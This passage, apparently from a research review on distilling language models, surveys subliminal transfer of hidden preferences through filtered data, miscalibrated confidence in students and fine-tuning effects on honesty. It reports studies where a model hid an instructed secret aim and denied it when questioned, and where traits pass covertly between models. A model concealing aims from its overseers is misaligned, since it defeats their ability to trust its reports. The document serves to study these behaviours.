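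The preference also depended on the system prompt that had preceded every training example. At rank 32, the students named wolves 50 per cent of the time under that prompt, which was Qwen's standard one, but 13 per cent of the time with an empty prompt. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only where the name "Qwen" appeared in the prompt.

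These results show that the standard animal experiments are fragile, but the claim in the paper's title is too broad. The digit classifier experiment trains all the model's weights, and many of the strongest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. When Blank and colleagues used stronger steering vectors instead of system prompts, some of the effect also transferred under full fine-tuning.

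The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, training with Adam produced a preference but training with plain gradient descent did not, even when both reached a similar training loss. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also adjusts each weight's step to the usual size of its gradient.

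Blank and colleagues trace this to a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100 and another, which would help install the teacher's vector, has a gradient of 1. Plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 100 times as far as the second, and a learning rate small enough to keep the first stable barely changes the second. Adam moves both by similar amounts. When Blank and colleagues froze the parameters with the largest gradients and gave the rest equal scaling, plain gradient descent also passed on the preference.

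The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but this failure is consistent with it because the theorem guarantees only that a small step will not move the student away from the teacher. The student may move too little to change any answer, or mostly in directions unrelated to cats. A prompted teacher also has the same weights as the untrained student, so the step $\Delta$ in the theorem is zero. The argument applies only if one treats the prompt as equivalent to a change in weights, which is reasonable to the extent that a steering vector can replace the prompt. Blank and colleagues note that Nief and colleagues did get plain gradient descent to work by tuning its settings, but could not reproduce this themselves.

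A failed transfer does not mean that the trait was missing from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's system prompt from its numbers. If the teacher used prompt $s^*$, the expected loss of the original model under another prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

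The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt fits the data better than the one that produced them. Searching all possible prompts is impossible, but an approximate search on Qwen's number lists found prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

The search also worked on numbers from Llama models, whose students had hardly changed under the usual training. Hu and colleagues then altered the training, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the vectors that represent input tokens. Students trained in either way showed the preference, so the information had been in the data even though the usual training had not turned it into behaviour.

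### A preference without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) produced animal preferences in a model without a teacher. They made lists of training numbers with an ordinary random number generator. For each number, they calculated how much training on it should push a small Llama model toward naming a chosen animal, by comparing the number's gradient with the animal's. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left some numbers out of the loss.

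The untrained model named elephants 17 per cent of the time. Long and Paulo raised the rate to 80 per cent by leaving out the 27 per cent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest toward elephants lowered it to about zero, and leaving out random numbers made almost no difference. Numbers with moderate scores also had some effect, so the signal was less concentrated than in Schrodi and colleagues' divergence tokens.

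Random numbers contain no information about elephants, so the link between the two must lie in the student's weights. A teacher with a trait can favour the numbers that activate such a link, and so can deliberate selection. Long and Paulo used the gradient for elephants to choose which numbers to leave out, so the trait still had a source. The useful numbers differed between models, and even between copies trained with the same method but different random seeds.

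The experiment also shows how local the theorem's reasoning is. Scores calculated on the untrained model raised the elephant rate to only 25 to 28 per cent, while the much stronger results came from scores calculated on a copy that had already trained on all the random numbers.

### Transfer between unrelated models

One result seems to conflict with the need for shared weights. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a hidden preference for a person, country or religion and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They filtered out visible references to the preference and trained models from other families on the answers. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, a Llama student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 74 per cent of tests and a Qwen student in 96 per cent. A Gemma 4 student, from the teacher's own family, named him in only 6 per cent.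 Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named him.

These controls rule out training on short answers as the cause of the preference. But sentences have meanings that number lists lack, and the filters may have missed some of them. In data from a teacher that favored the United Kingdom, one filter removed a condolence that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" because it sounded British. Many subtler cases may have remained, and a slight bias across thousands of answers could be enough to pass the preference to a student.

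Several results fit this explanation. The preference often survived when another model paraphrased every answer, whereas small changes destroy the signal in number lists. Open-ended requests, which leave the teacher more choice of words, produced stronger transfer. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell apart four such datasets and a neutral one. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so the filtered answers still had recognisable traces of their teachers' preferences.

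Leaked meaning does not fully explain the transfer. Draganov and colleagues also used steering vectors to make a teacher express its fondness openly, and they did not filter its answers. Most students picked up less of the preference from these answers than from the filtered ones. The researchers call this confusing. They suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, but they have not identified the features responsible.

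Hu and colleagues report related evidence from text that no biased teacher wrote. They used a small OLMo model to select, from an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers, the pairs it favoured more strongly when its prompt described a trait. Training on these pairs made five models, four of them unrelated to OLMo 2, more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. Since the selector wrote none of the answers, the pairs must contain something that different models respond to in similar ways.

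Phantom transfer is therefore real, but it probably works through associations that many models share and that are too faint for the filters to catch. It is not evidence that the hidden signal in number lists can pass between unrelated models.

### What a smaller student can recover

Blank and colleagues tested what happens when teacher and student differ in size by training Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on number lists from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher that favoured cats. The table shows how often each model named cats as its favourite animal.

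| Student size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion (same weights as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the student with the teacher's weights acquired the preference. Students of other sizes from the same family did not, probably because each size was pretrained separately and so represents a love of cats with a different direction. A student that shares the teacher's base model can recover an internal direction from outputs in which a reader would see no sign of it. If the base models differ, most of this hidden signal is lost, and the student has to learn from what the outputs mean.

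Because of this, the third view explains less about how a small model learns from a large one, but it matters more when teacher and student share weights. For example, a developer may fine-tune a model into a specialist and then use that specialist to teach another copy of the original. A smaller student made by pruning its teacher, like Ministral 3, is an intermediate case.

Learning a new skill seems to require more information from the teacher than recovering a direction does. A student that comes to prefer owls already knew what owls are, and training only changed how it uses that knowledge. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the learning of a new skill with a task whose answers are four numbers, using continuations of unrelated word lists as training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the teacher scored 0.92. A student that learned from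 the teacher's probabilities scored 0.38, and one that learned from its sampled words scored 0.

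## Calibration

The confidence a model should express depends on its own accuracy. If a teacher's answers labelled "90 per cent sure" are right 90 per cent of the time, a student that copies the label but is right only half the time when using it is 40 percentage points overconfident, even though the labels in its training data were accurate for the teacher.

Let $\mu_T(x)$ be the teacher's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_S(x)$ the student's. A student that copies a calibrated teacher's confidence is overconfident by $\mu_T(x) - \mu_S(x)$ on average, which is the difference in their accuracy. This error disappears only if the student becomes as accurate as the teacher. If the student becomes more accurate than the teacher, it is underconfident by the size of the difference.

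Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, made this argument about models that imitate people. If a demonstrator has information $h$ that the model lacks, the model's best imitation of an action $x$ is an average over what $h$ might be:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Drawing from this distribution means guessing $h$ and then acting as if one had observed it. For example, suppose a doctor reads an accurate test that is positive for half of all patients and writes a firm diagnosis each time. A model that never sees the test but otherwise imitates the doctor perfectly will write each diagnosis half the time. It will always sound certain but be right for only half of the patients.

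Larger teachers and smaller students usually see the same prompt, but Gao points out that the problem can occur even when the teacher has no extra information. A student that is worse at mental arithmetic than its teacher will use a calculator too rarely if it copies how often the teacher used one, and nothing in its output will show that it guessed.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the differences:

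$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the result $r_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - r_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Here are three students that each get half of their answers right:

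| Student | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% on half of its answers and 10% on the rest, and is right at those rates | 0 | 0.09 |

Only the last student's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards this. AUROC measures it directly, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

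A simpler measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE is never smaller than the size of this gap. If ECE is much larger, the model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

### A teacher with extra information

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) developed the argument for on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the question $x$, while the teacher also sees some context $z$, such as a correct solution. $R$ is 1 when the answer is right, so the student's chance of success is $\mu(x) = \Pr(R=1 \mid x)$ and the teacher's is $\mu_T(x,z) = \Pr(R=1 \mid x,z)$. Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions, in which $A$ is the written reasoning and answer, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how much the responses vary.

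| In words | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student cannot work out the teacher's confidence | $I(R;Z \mid X) > 0$ | No function of $x$ equals $\mu_T(x,z)$. The best guess is $\mu(x)$, with squared error $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T \mid X)] > 0$ |
| The teacher's responses vary less | $I(A;Z \mid X) > 0$ | $\mathbb{E}[H(A \mid X,Z)] < H(A \mid X)$, with each expectation taken over its conditions |
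| The teacher's confidence is too high for the student | On average, the training contexts make success more likely | $\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)] > 0$ |

Suppose the chance of success is 0.9 with half of the possible contexts and 0.1 with the other half. The best a model that sees only the question can do is predict 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. Developers normally train only with the helpful contexts. The teacher's confidence is then 0.9, and the student ends up 40 percentage points overconfident.

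The optimism result nearly restates its assumption, but the assumption is reasonable because developers choose contexts that help. The entropy result does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' claim that matching a more certain teacher by reverse KL makes the student too certain as well, because the effect depends on the contexts. If the teacher favours one answer by 0.9 to 0.1 in half of the contexts and the other answer equally strongly in the rest, the student minimises average reverse KL by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. The student becomes too certain when most contexts for a question favour the same answer, as correct solutions do.

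The proposed remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the stated confidence with the student's measured success rate. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the answers. If five of eight attempts succeed, the training program replaces the student's stated confidence with 0.625. It makes the same change in the teacher's context, where the figure was originally close to 1. Distillation then proceeds as usual. Eight attempts were enough in practice, but fewer left the student overconfident.

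The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on a test of software tool use. The ordinary method is self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher sees a demonstration.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before distillation | 31.0% | 0.897 | +58.7 | 0.587 |
| Science, SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | +48.1 | 0.486 |
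| Science, SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| Tools, before distillation | 64.7% | 0.971 | +32.4 | 0.324 |
| Tools, SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | +32.0 | 0.321 |
| Tools, SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 0.699 | −0.7 | 0.228 |

On science questions, SDFT raised mean confidence from 0.90 to 0.97, but accuracy rose by more, so the overconfidence gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The gap shrank in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two distillation methods, although they write that ordinary distillation made overconfidence worse. Mean confidence did rise every time, though it had little room to. The experiments therefore show that severe overconfidence remained after distillation, but not that distillation caused it.

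The model's ranking of its answers gives better evidence of harm. On the tool test, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09 under SDFT, because the model assigned near-certain confidence to almost every answer. CaOPD raised it to 0.56. But CaOPD's calibration on that test was worse than its gap of −0.7 points suggests. Its ECE of 0.228 means that large errors in both directions cancelled out in the gap.

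Reinforcement learning is another possible remedy. Gao expected it to improve calibration, because an agent with the wrong level of confidence earns less reward. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that adds a Brier penalty to the reward. On science questions, its ECE was 0.143, about the same as the 0.141 of CaOPD with a stronger distillation method, but its accuracy was much lower, at 65.8 per cent compared with 80.3.

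These results concern a teacher that is the same model with extra information, so they apply to a larger teacher only by analogy. A larger teacher answers from the question alone, so its success rate is a function of $x$, which a student could in principle learn to predict. The proposition about what the student cannot work out therefore no longer holds. The result about optimism carries over more easily, since a larger teacher is also right more often than its student. Even a student that predicted the teacher's success rate perfectly would overstate its own on average.

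### Students of a larger reasoning model

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the stated confidence of two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, comparing each with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. SimpleQA and FreshQA are tests of factual knowledge. Expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA is calculated only on the questions a model attempted.

| | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | R1's student, 14 billion | R1 |
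|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics, accuracy | 11.3% | 46.7% | 68.0% |
| AIME mathematics, ECE | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.136 |
| GPQA Diamond science, accuracy | 35.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| GPQA Diamond science, ECE | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.7% |
| SimpleQA, ECE | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.324 |
| Questions not attempted, SimpleQA and FreshQA | 1,136 | 102 | 81 |

The student was better calibrated than the comparison model where it was also more accurate, but worse calibrated on SimpleQA, where it was not more accurate. Much of the improvement on AIME probably came from accuracy alone. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an upper limit on mean confidence, which is 87 per cent for the comparison model, 81 for the student and 82 for R1. Mean confidence may therefore have been roughly the same for all three models, despite their very different abilities. The student's confidence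 scores did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better on AIME, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the comparison model. On SimpleQA, AUROC was about 0.6 for both.

The factual tests fit the central argument. R1 attempted nearly every question and answered many correctly. Its student attempted nearly as many without the same knowledge, which makes it more likely to make false claims. Imitation may not be the only cause. The comparison model had general alignment training, which may have taught it to decline questions, and the student may never have learned to do so.

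Further reinforcement learning on programming problems lowered the student's ECE on AIME from 0.342 to 0.222, but on SimpleQA only from 0.719 to 0.705.

### When probabilities pass safely

When a student trains on its teacher's token probabilities, its confidence can fall to match its weaker knowledge without any adjustment to the targets. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the rest, and a weaker student cannot tell the two groups apart. The student minimises forward KL by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, which is calibrated because "yes" is right half the time. A student that learns to write "90 per cent sure" does not become less confident in this way, because the teacher is 90 per cent sure of every answer and writes the phrase after each one.

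As expected, Busbridge and colleagues found that in language models with 198 million parameters, students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated against the actual next words in real text, while those trained only on the teacher's most likely word were overconfident. More training improved calibration with the full distribution and worsened it with the top word alone.

The teacher's top word is a biased training target, whereas words sampled from the teacher match its probabilities on average. A developer who samples several responses to each prompt but keeps only the one the teacher rates most likely would bring the bias back.

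A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities also learns its overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports that a teacher language model was 74.5 per cent confident on multiple-choice questions but answered only 44.7 per cent correctly. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48 per cent confident and 26.6 per cent accurate. A probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the teacher's internal activations, was 52 per cent confident and 50.3 per cent accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5 per cent confident and 29.4 per cent accurate. The teacher's activations held a better-calibrated signal than its outputs, but using it requires access to the teacher's weights.

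Most of the evidence that calibrated teachers are better teachers comes from image classifiers. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers into each of two small networks on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92 and 90 per cent of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68 and 56 per cent. Softening the teachers' probabilities with a higher temperature, which does not change the teachers' accuracy, raised the students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in six teacher-student pairs with similar architectures. These results agree with Fan and colleagues' view that poor teacher calibration contributes to the capability gap. However, Kim, Park and colleagues assessed the students by their accuracy, so the study does not show that the students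 inherited the teachers' calibration.

Two other studies did measure the students' calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a student of a well-calibrated classifier closely matched its teacher's accuracy and calibration, and a student of an overconfident one was better calibrated than its teacher. The method trained students on blends of images, which the paper credits with reducing overconfidence, so the teacher was not the only influence on their calibration. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of calibrated teachers had lower ECE when the test data differed from the training data.

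*Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020), a paper on classifiers, argues the opposite. Larger networks tend to give their chosen answer a higher probability, so the paper describes confidence as "hardly transferable" to a smaller network and normalises the outputs to remove the difference. These findings are compatible because the student in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* that matched its teacher's calibration also matched its accuracy, so the teacher's confidence was the right one to copy.

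### Confidence labels a student can learn

When the student is less accurate, the developer needs another source for the confidence in the training text. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such sources in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, replaced the confidence stated in each response with one from the source being tested, and trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses. One source was a probe that uses the model's activations just before it answers to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

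| Confidence in the training text | ECE, trivia | ECE, three other factual tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement, unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of the model's attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe score averaged over all attempts at the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The students were almost equally accurate, so the labels mainly changed their confidence. A student trained on the unchanged statements was nearly as miscalibrated as the original model, whose ECE on the other tests was 0.542.

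These results complicate the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. The student should state its own success rate, but that rate was not the best label to train on. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the measured success rate was much closer than the probe score to the model's true accuracy on each training question, with a typical error of 0.07 compared with 0.26, yet the student trained on it was worse calibrated than the one trained on the probe score.

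Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn the probe's score because the score reflects something in the model's activations that the student can recognise in new questions. Success rates also vary between questions in ways the activations do not reflect, and a student can only memorise those differences. In support of this, when they kept the values of the success rates but assigned them to responses in the order of the probe's scores, ECE on the other tests fell from 0.228 to 0.145.

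Neither the probe nor its student detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently. The teacher and student were also the same size and from the same pretrained family. For a smaller student, a developer would probably have to fit the probe to the student's own activations, since the larger model's activations would reflect the larger model's knowledge.

A stronger teacher can still help by judging what the student wrote. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. The first training stage used each model's own reasoning, labeled by a program that checked the claims against search results. In the second stage, Qwen3-14B taught models of 4 and 8 billion parameters by on-policy distillation.

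| Average factuality score | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 65.6 |
| After training on its own checked reasoning | 63.2 | 69.1 |
| After on-policy distillation as well | 66.1 | 70.6 |

The score combines the number of claims that search results support with the share of claims they support. This transfer fits the central argument, because the teacher was scoring steps that the student had already written. A claim's truth does not depend on who wrote it, and a model that knows more can judge it better.

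There is little evidence on calibration itself. Luo and colleagues measured it by AUC, a ranking measure like AUROC, and found an improvement. But a model can rank its steps well and still be far too confident in all of them. The first-stage labels had also tied each student's markings to its own mistakes before the teacher was involved.

### Spread within a student and between students

A student's answers can vary without its confidence being right. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* distinguishes the spread of answers that a single student gives to the same question from the disagreement between students trained separately in the same way. Ideally, each student's spread would match the teacher's, and separately trained students would agree.

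Training on one sampled response per question tends to make a student overconfident. If a teacher answers A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, one student may be trained only on A and another only on B. Each then gives its answer confidently, and the teacher's uncertainty shows up only as disagreement between the students, which a user with just one of them cannot see.

The paper measured this disagreement by distilling 1,000 students at each of several levels of noise in the teacher's answers. The disagreement grew in proportion to the noise variance in linear regression, as the theory predicts, and faster than that in neural networks. The paper proposes averaging several teacher responses, and also weighting the teacher's and student's estimates by the inverse of their variances. If the teacher's estimate has a variance of 1 and the student's has a variance of 4, the weights are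 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate varies less, but it can still be overconfident.

### Agents

Most of these experiments score confidence in a single answer. An agent takes many steps, and calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. If a task needs two steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the steps always fail together, but only 81 per cent when they fail independently.

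Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define a calibration-transfer gap as how wrong a method of estimating success can be when it is calibrated on the teacher's histories of actions but applied to the student's. The student's imitation errors can accumulate and lead it into situations the teacher rarely meets. Even in familiar situations, the estimate is too optimistic if the teacher would recover and the student would not.

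On-policy distillation might reduce the gap because it trains the student on its own histories, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this in the work they reviewed. They also found no study that checked whether a distilled agent's confidence that it would finish a task matched how often it did.

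## Honesty

A student trained on an honest teacher's text might learn to repeat the teacher's true sentences, to imitate habits such as admitting ignorance, or to match what it says to what it itself believes. Honesty is the third of these, and a student can learn the first two without it.

As with calibration, the right pattern of answering and abstaining depends on the student. Suppose a teacher can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. A weaker student can answer 50 correctly, including 5 that the teacher can't. If the student copies the teacher's pattern, it will make up 35 answers and abstain on 5 questions it could have answered. An honest student would answer its own 50 and abstain on the rest.

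### Training on answers the student does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation can teach a model to make things up. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers from it. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "sci-fi" teaches the model to report facts from the graph. But if the graph does not contain the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to give answers that it cannot read from the graph.

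Whoever writes a model's training answers, whether a person or another model, usually can't see what the model being trained knows. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) more.

Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it hasn't already learned may memorise it, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its training examples, and generalising from examples like this teaches it to answer without grounds. Goldberg added that a student of GPT models may also learn to abstain on questions it could answer, because the teacher couldn't answer them.

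Schulman and Goldberg both proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy, because it scores answers that the model produces itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average when it answers, so answering is better than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above two thirds. This scoring ties the decision to answer to the model's own chance of being right, which copying a teacher's answer does not do.

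Readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it could add the missing fact to the graph. One also pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, in which models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both their base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model and was small.

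In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was correct. Then they fine-tuned the model on correct answers, keeping the size of the training set fixed and varying the share of unknown facts.

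The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on new questions fell as it learned them. A linear equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning a number of unknown examples equal to a tenth of the training set was associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points.

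The harm was greatest when the model trained for a long time on facts from a single category. The table shows its accuracy on test questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning.

| Facts in the training set | Training stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in some random samples | 95.0% | 73.5% |
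| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were absent from the training data, though by less than half as much. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds, as Schulman's argument predicts.

Gekhman and colleagues reduced a model's wrong answers by changing the training answers to "I don't know" for facts the model had not already learned, which made up half of the training set. Out of 100 test questions, a model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. With the new labels it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The labels depended on what this particular model had already learned, so a developer would have to make new ones for each student.

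### Guessing or forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the damage but found evidence for a different cause. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set first rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained no unknown facts.

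Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that if learning unknown facts teaches a model to guess, the subject of those facts should not matter. They taught the model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two more sets mixed the two styles. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations for the invented places and for real cities.

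| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, the fall reached 39 points for recombined names and stayed between 0 and 4 points for identifiers. The model learned the new facts completely in every case. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the model. They describe this with a simple model of memory, in which each place $x$ has a vector $k_x$ and each country $y$ a vector $u_y$. Learning that a new place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the logit of country $y$ for a known place $h$ by

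$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece, while learning the same about an identifier hardly affects Milan.

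These results weaken Schulman's explanation for lost knowledge, but his argument was mainly about questions a model can't answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, so they would not have detected a model learning to guess when it didn't know the answer. A habit of guessing learned from random identifiers might also not transfer to real city names. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that models' responses to unfamiliar questions closely resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those responses were confident, the model answers confidently too. Fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's facts may therefore cause the student to lose facts it knew and to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer.

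Distillation can protect a model against forgetting known facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. Then they trained the model on all the facts while penalising it for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

A repeat of the comparison used 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data. An OpenAI model generated that text, so this was a real case of sampled-text distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting value. With a frozen copy of the student as an additional teacher, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak. An earlier version of the student is thus useful for preserving what the student knows, even if a stronger model teaches it everything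 else.

### Admissions that match the model's own beliefs

Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say it didn't know something when it really didn't. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) asked whether training a model to admit its mistakes would make it more honest about something unrelated, and whether the admissions had to be true or only sincere. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on prepared conversations and did not compare it with a stronger teacher, but their results bear on what a teacher's admissions can pass on to a student.

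The training set had 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. The assistant answered correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. The model trained on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit they were wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the model on long tasks in which its instructions contained a secret aim. In one, it was told to book group travel using only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more, and to keep this aim confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret aim. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and rarely confessed to an aim it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret aims it admitted with the share of its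 admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions drew out between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

In these conversations the model's beliefs were usually true. To separate belief from truth, Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70 per cent of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief and built two opposite training sets.

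| Answer in the conversation | Reply that matches the truth | Reply that matches the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer, which the model believes | "No, my answer was false" | "Yes, my answer was true" |
| The right answer, which the model doesn't believe | "Yes, my answer was true" | "No, my answer was false" |

Training the model on factually correct replies mostly failed to make it honest about its secret aims. Replies that matched its beliefs restored much but not all of the effect, even though all of them were factually wrong. The model apparently generalised the practice of reporting what it believed.

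The effect was also weaker when the model had not produced the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the replies and supplied the wrong answers as part of the conversation, it admitted far fewer secret aims on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of the four. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like the model's own, restored part of the effect.

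This suggests a difficulty for strong-to-weak supervision, because a teacher's admissions and corrections follow its own beliefs, which are usually closer to the truth than the student's. Where the two disagree, an honest teacher's replies match the truth but contradict the student's beliefs, and such replies did little to improve honesty in this experiment. A developer could instead let the student answer first, estimate its beliefs from repeated attempts, and train it to report them. Nobody has yet shown that this works when a smaller student learns from a stronger teacher.

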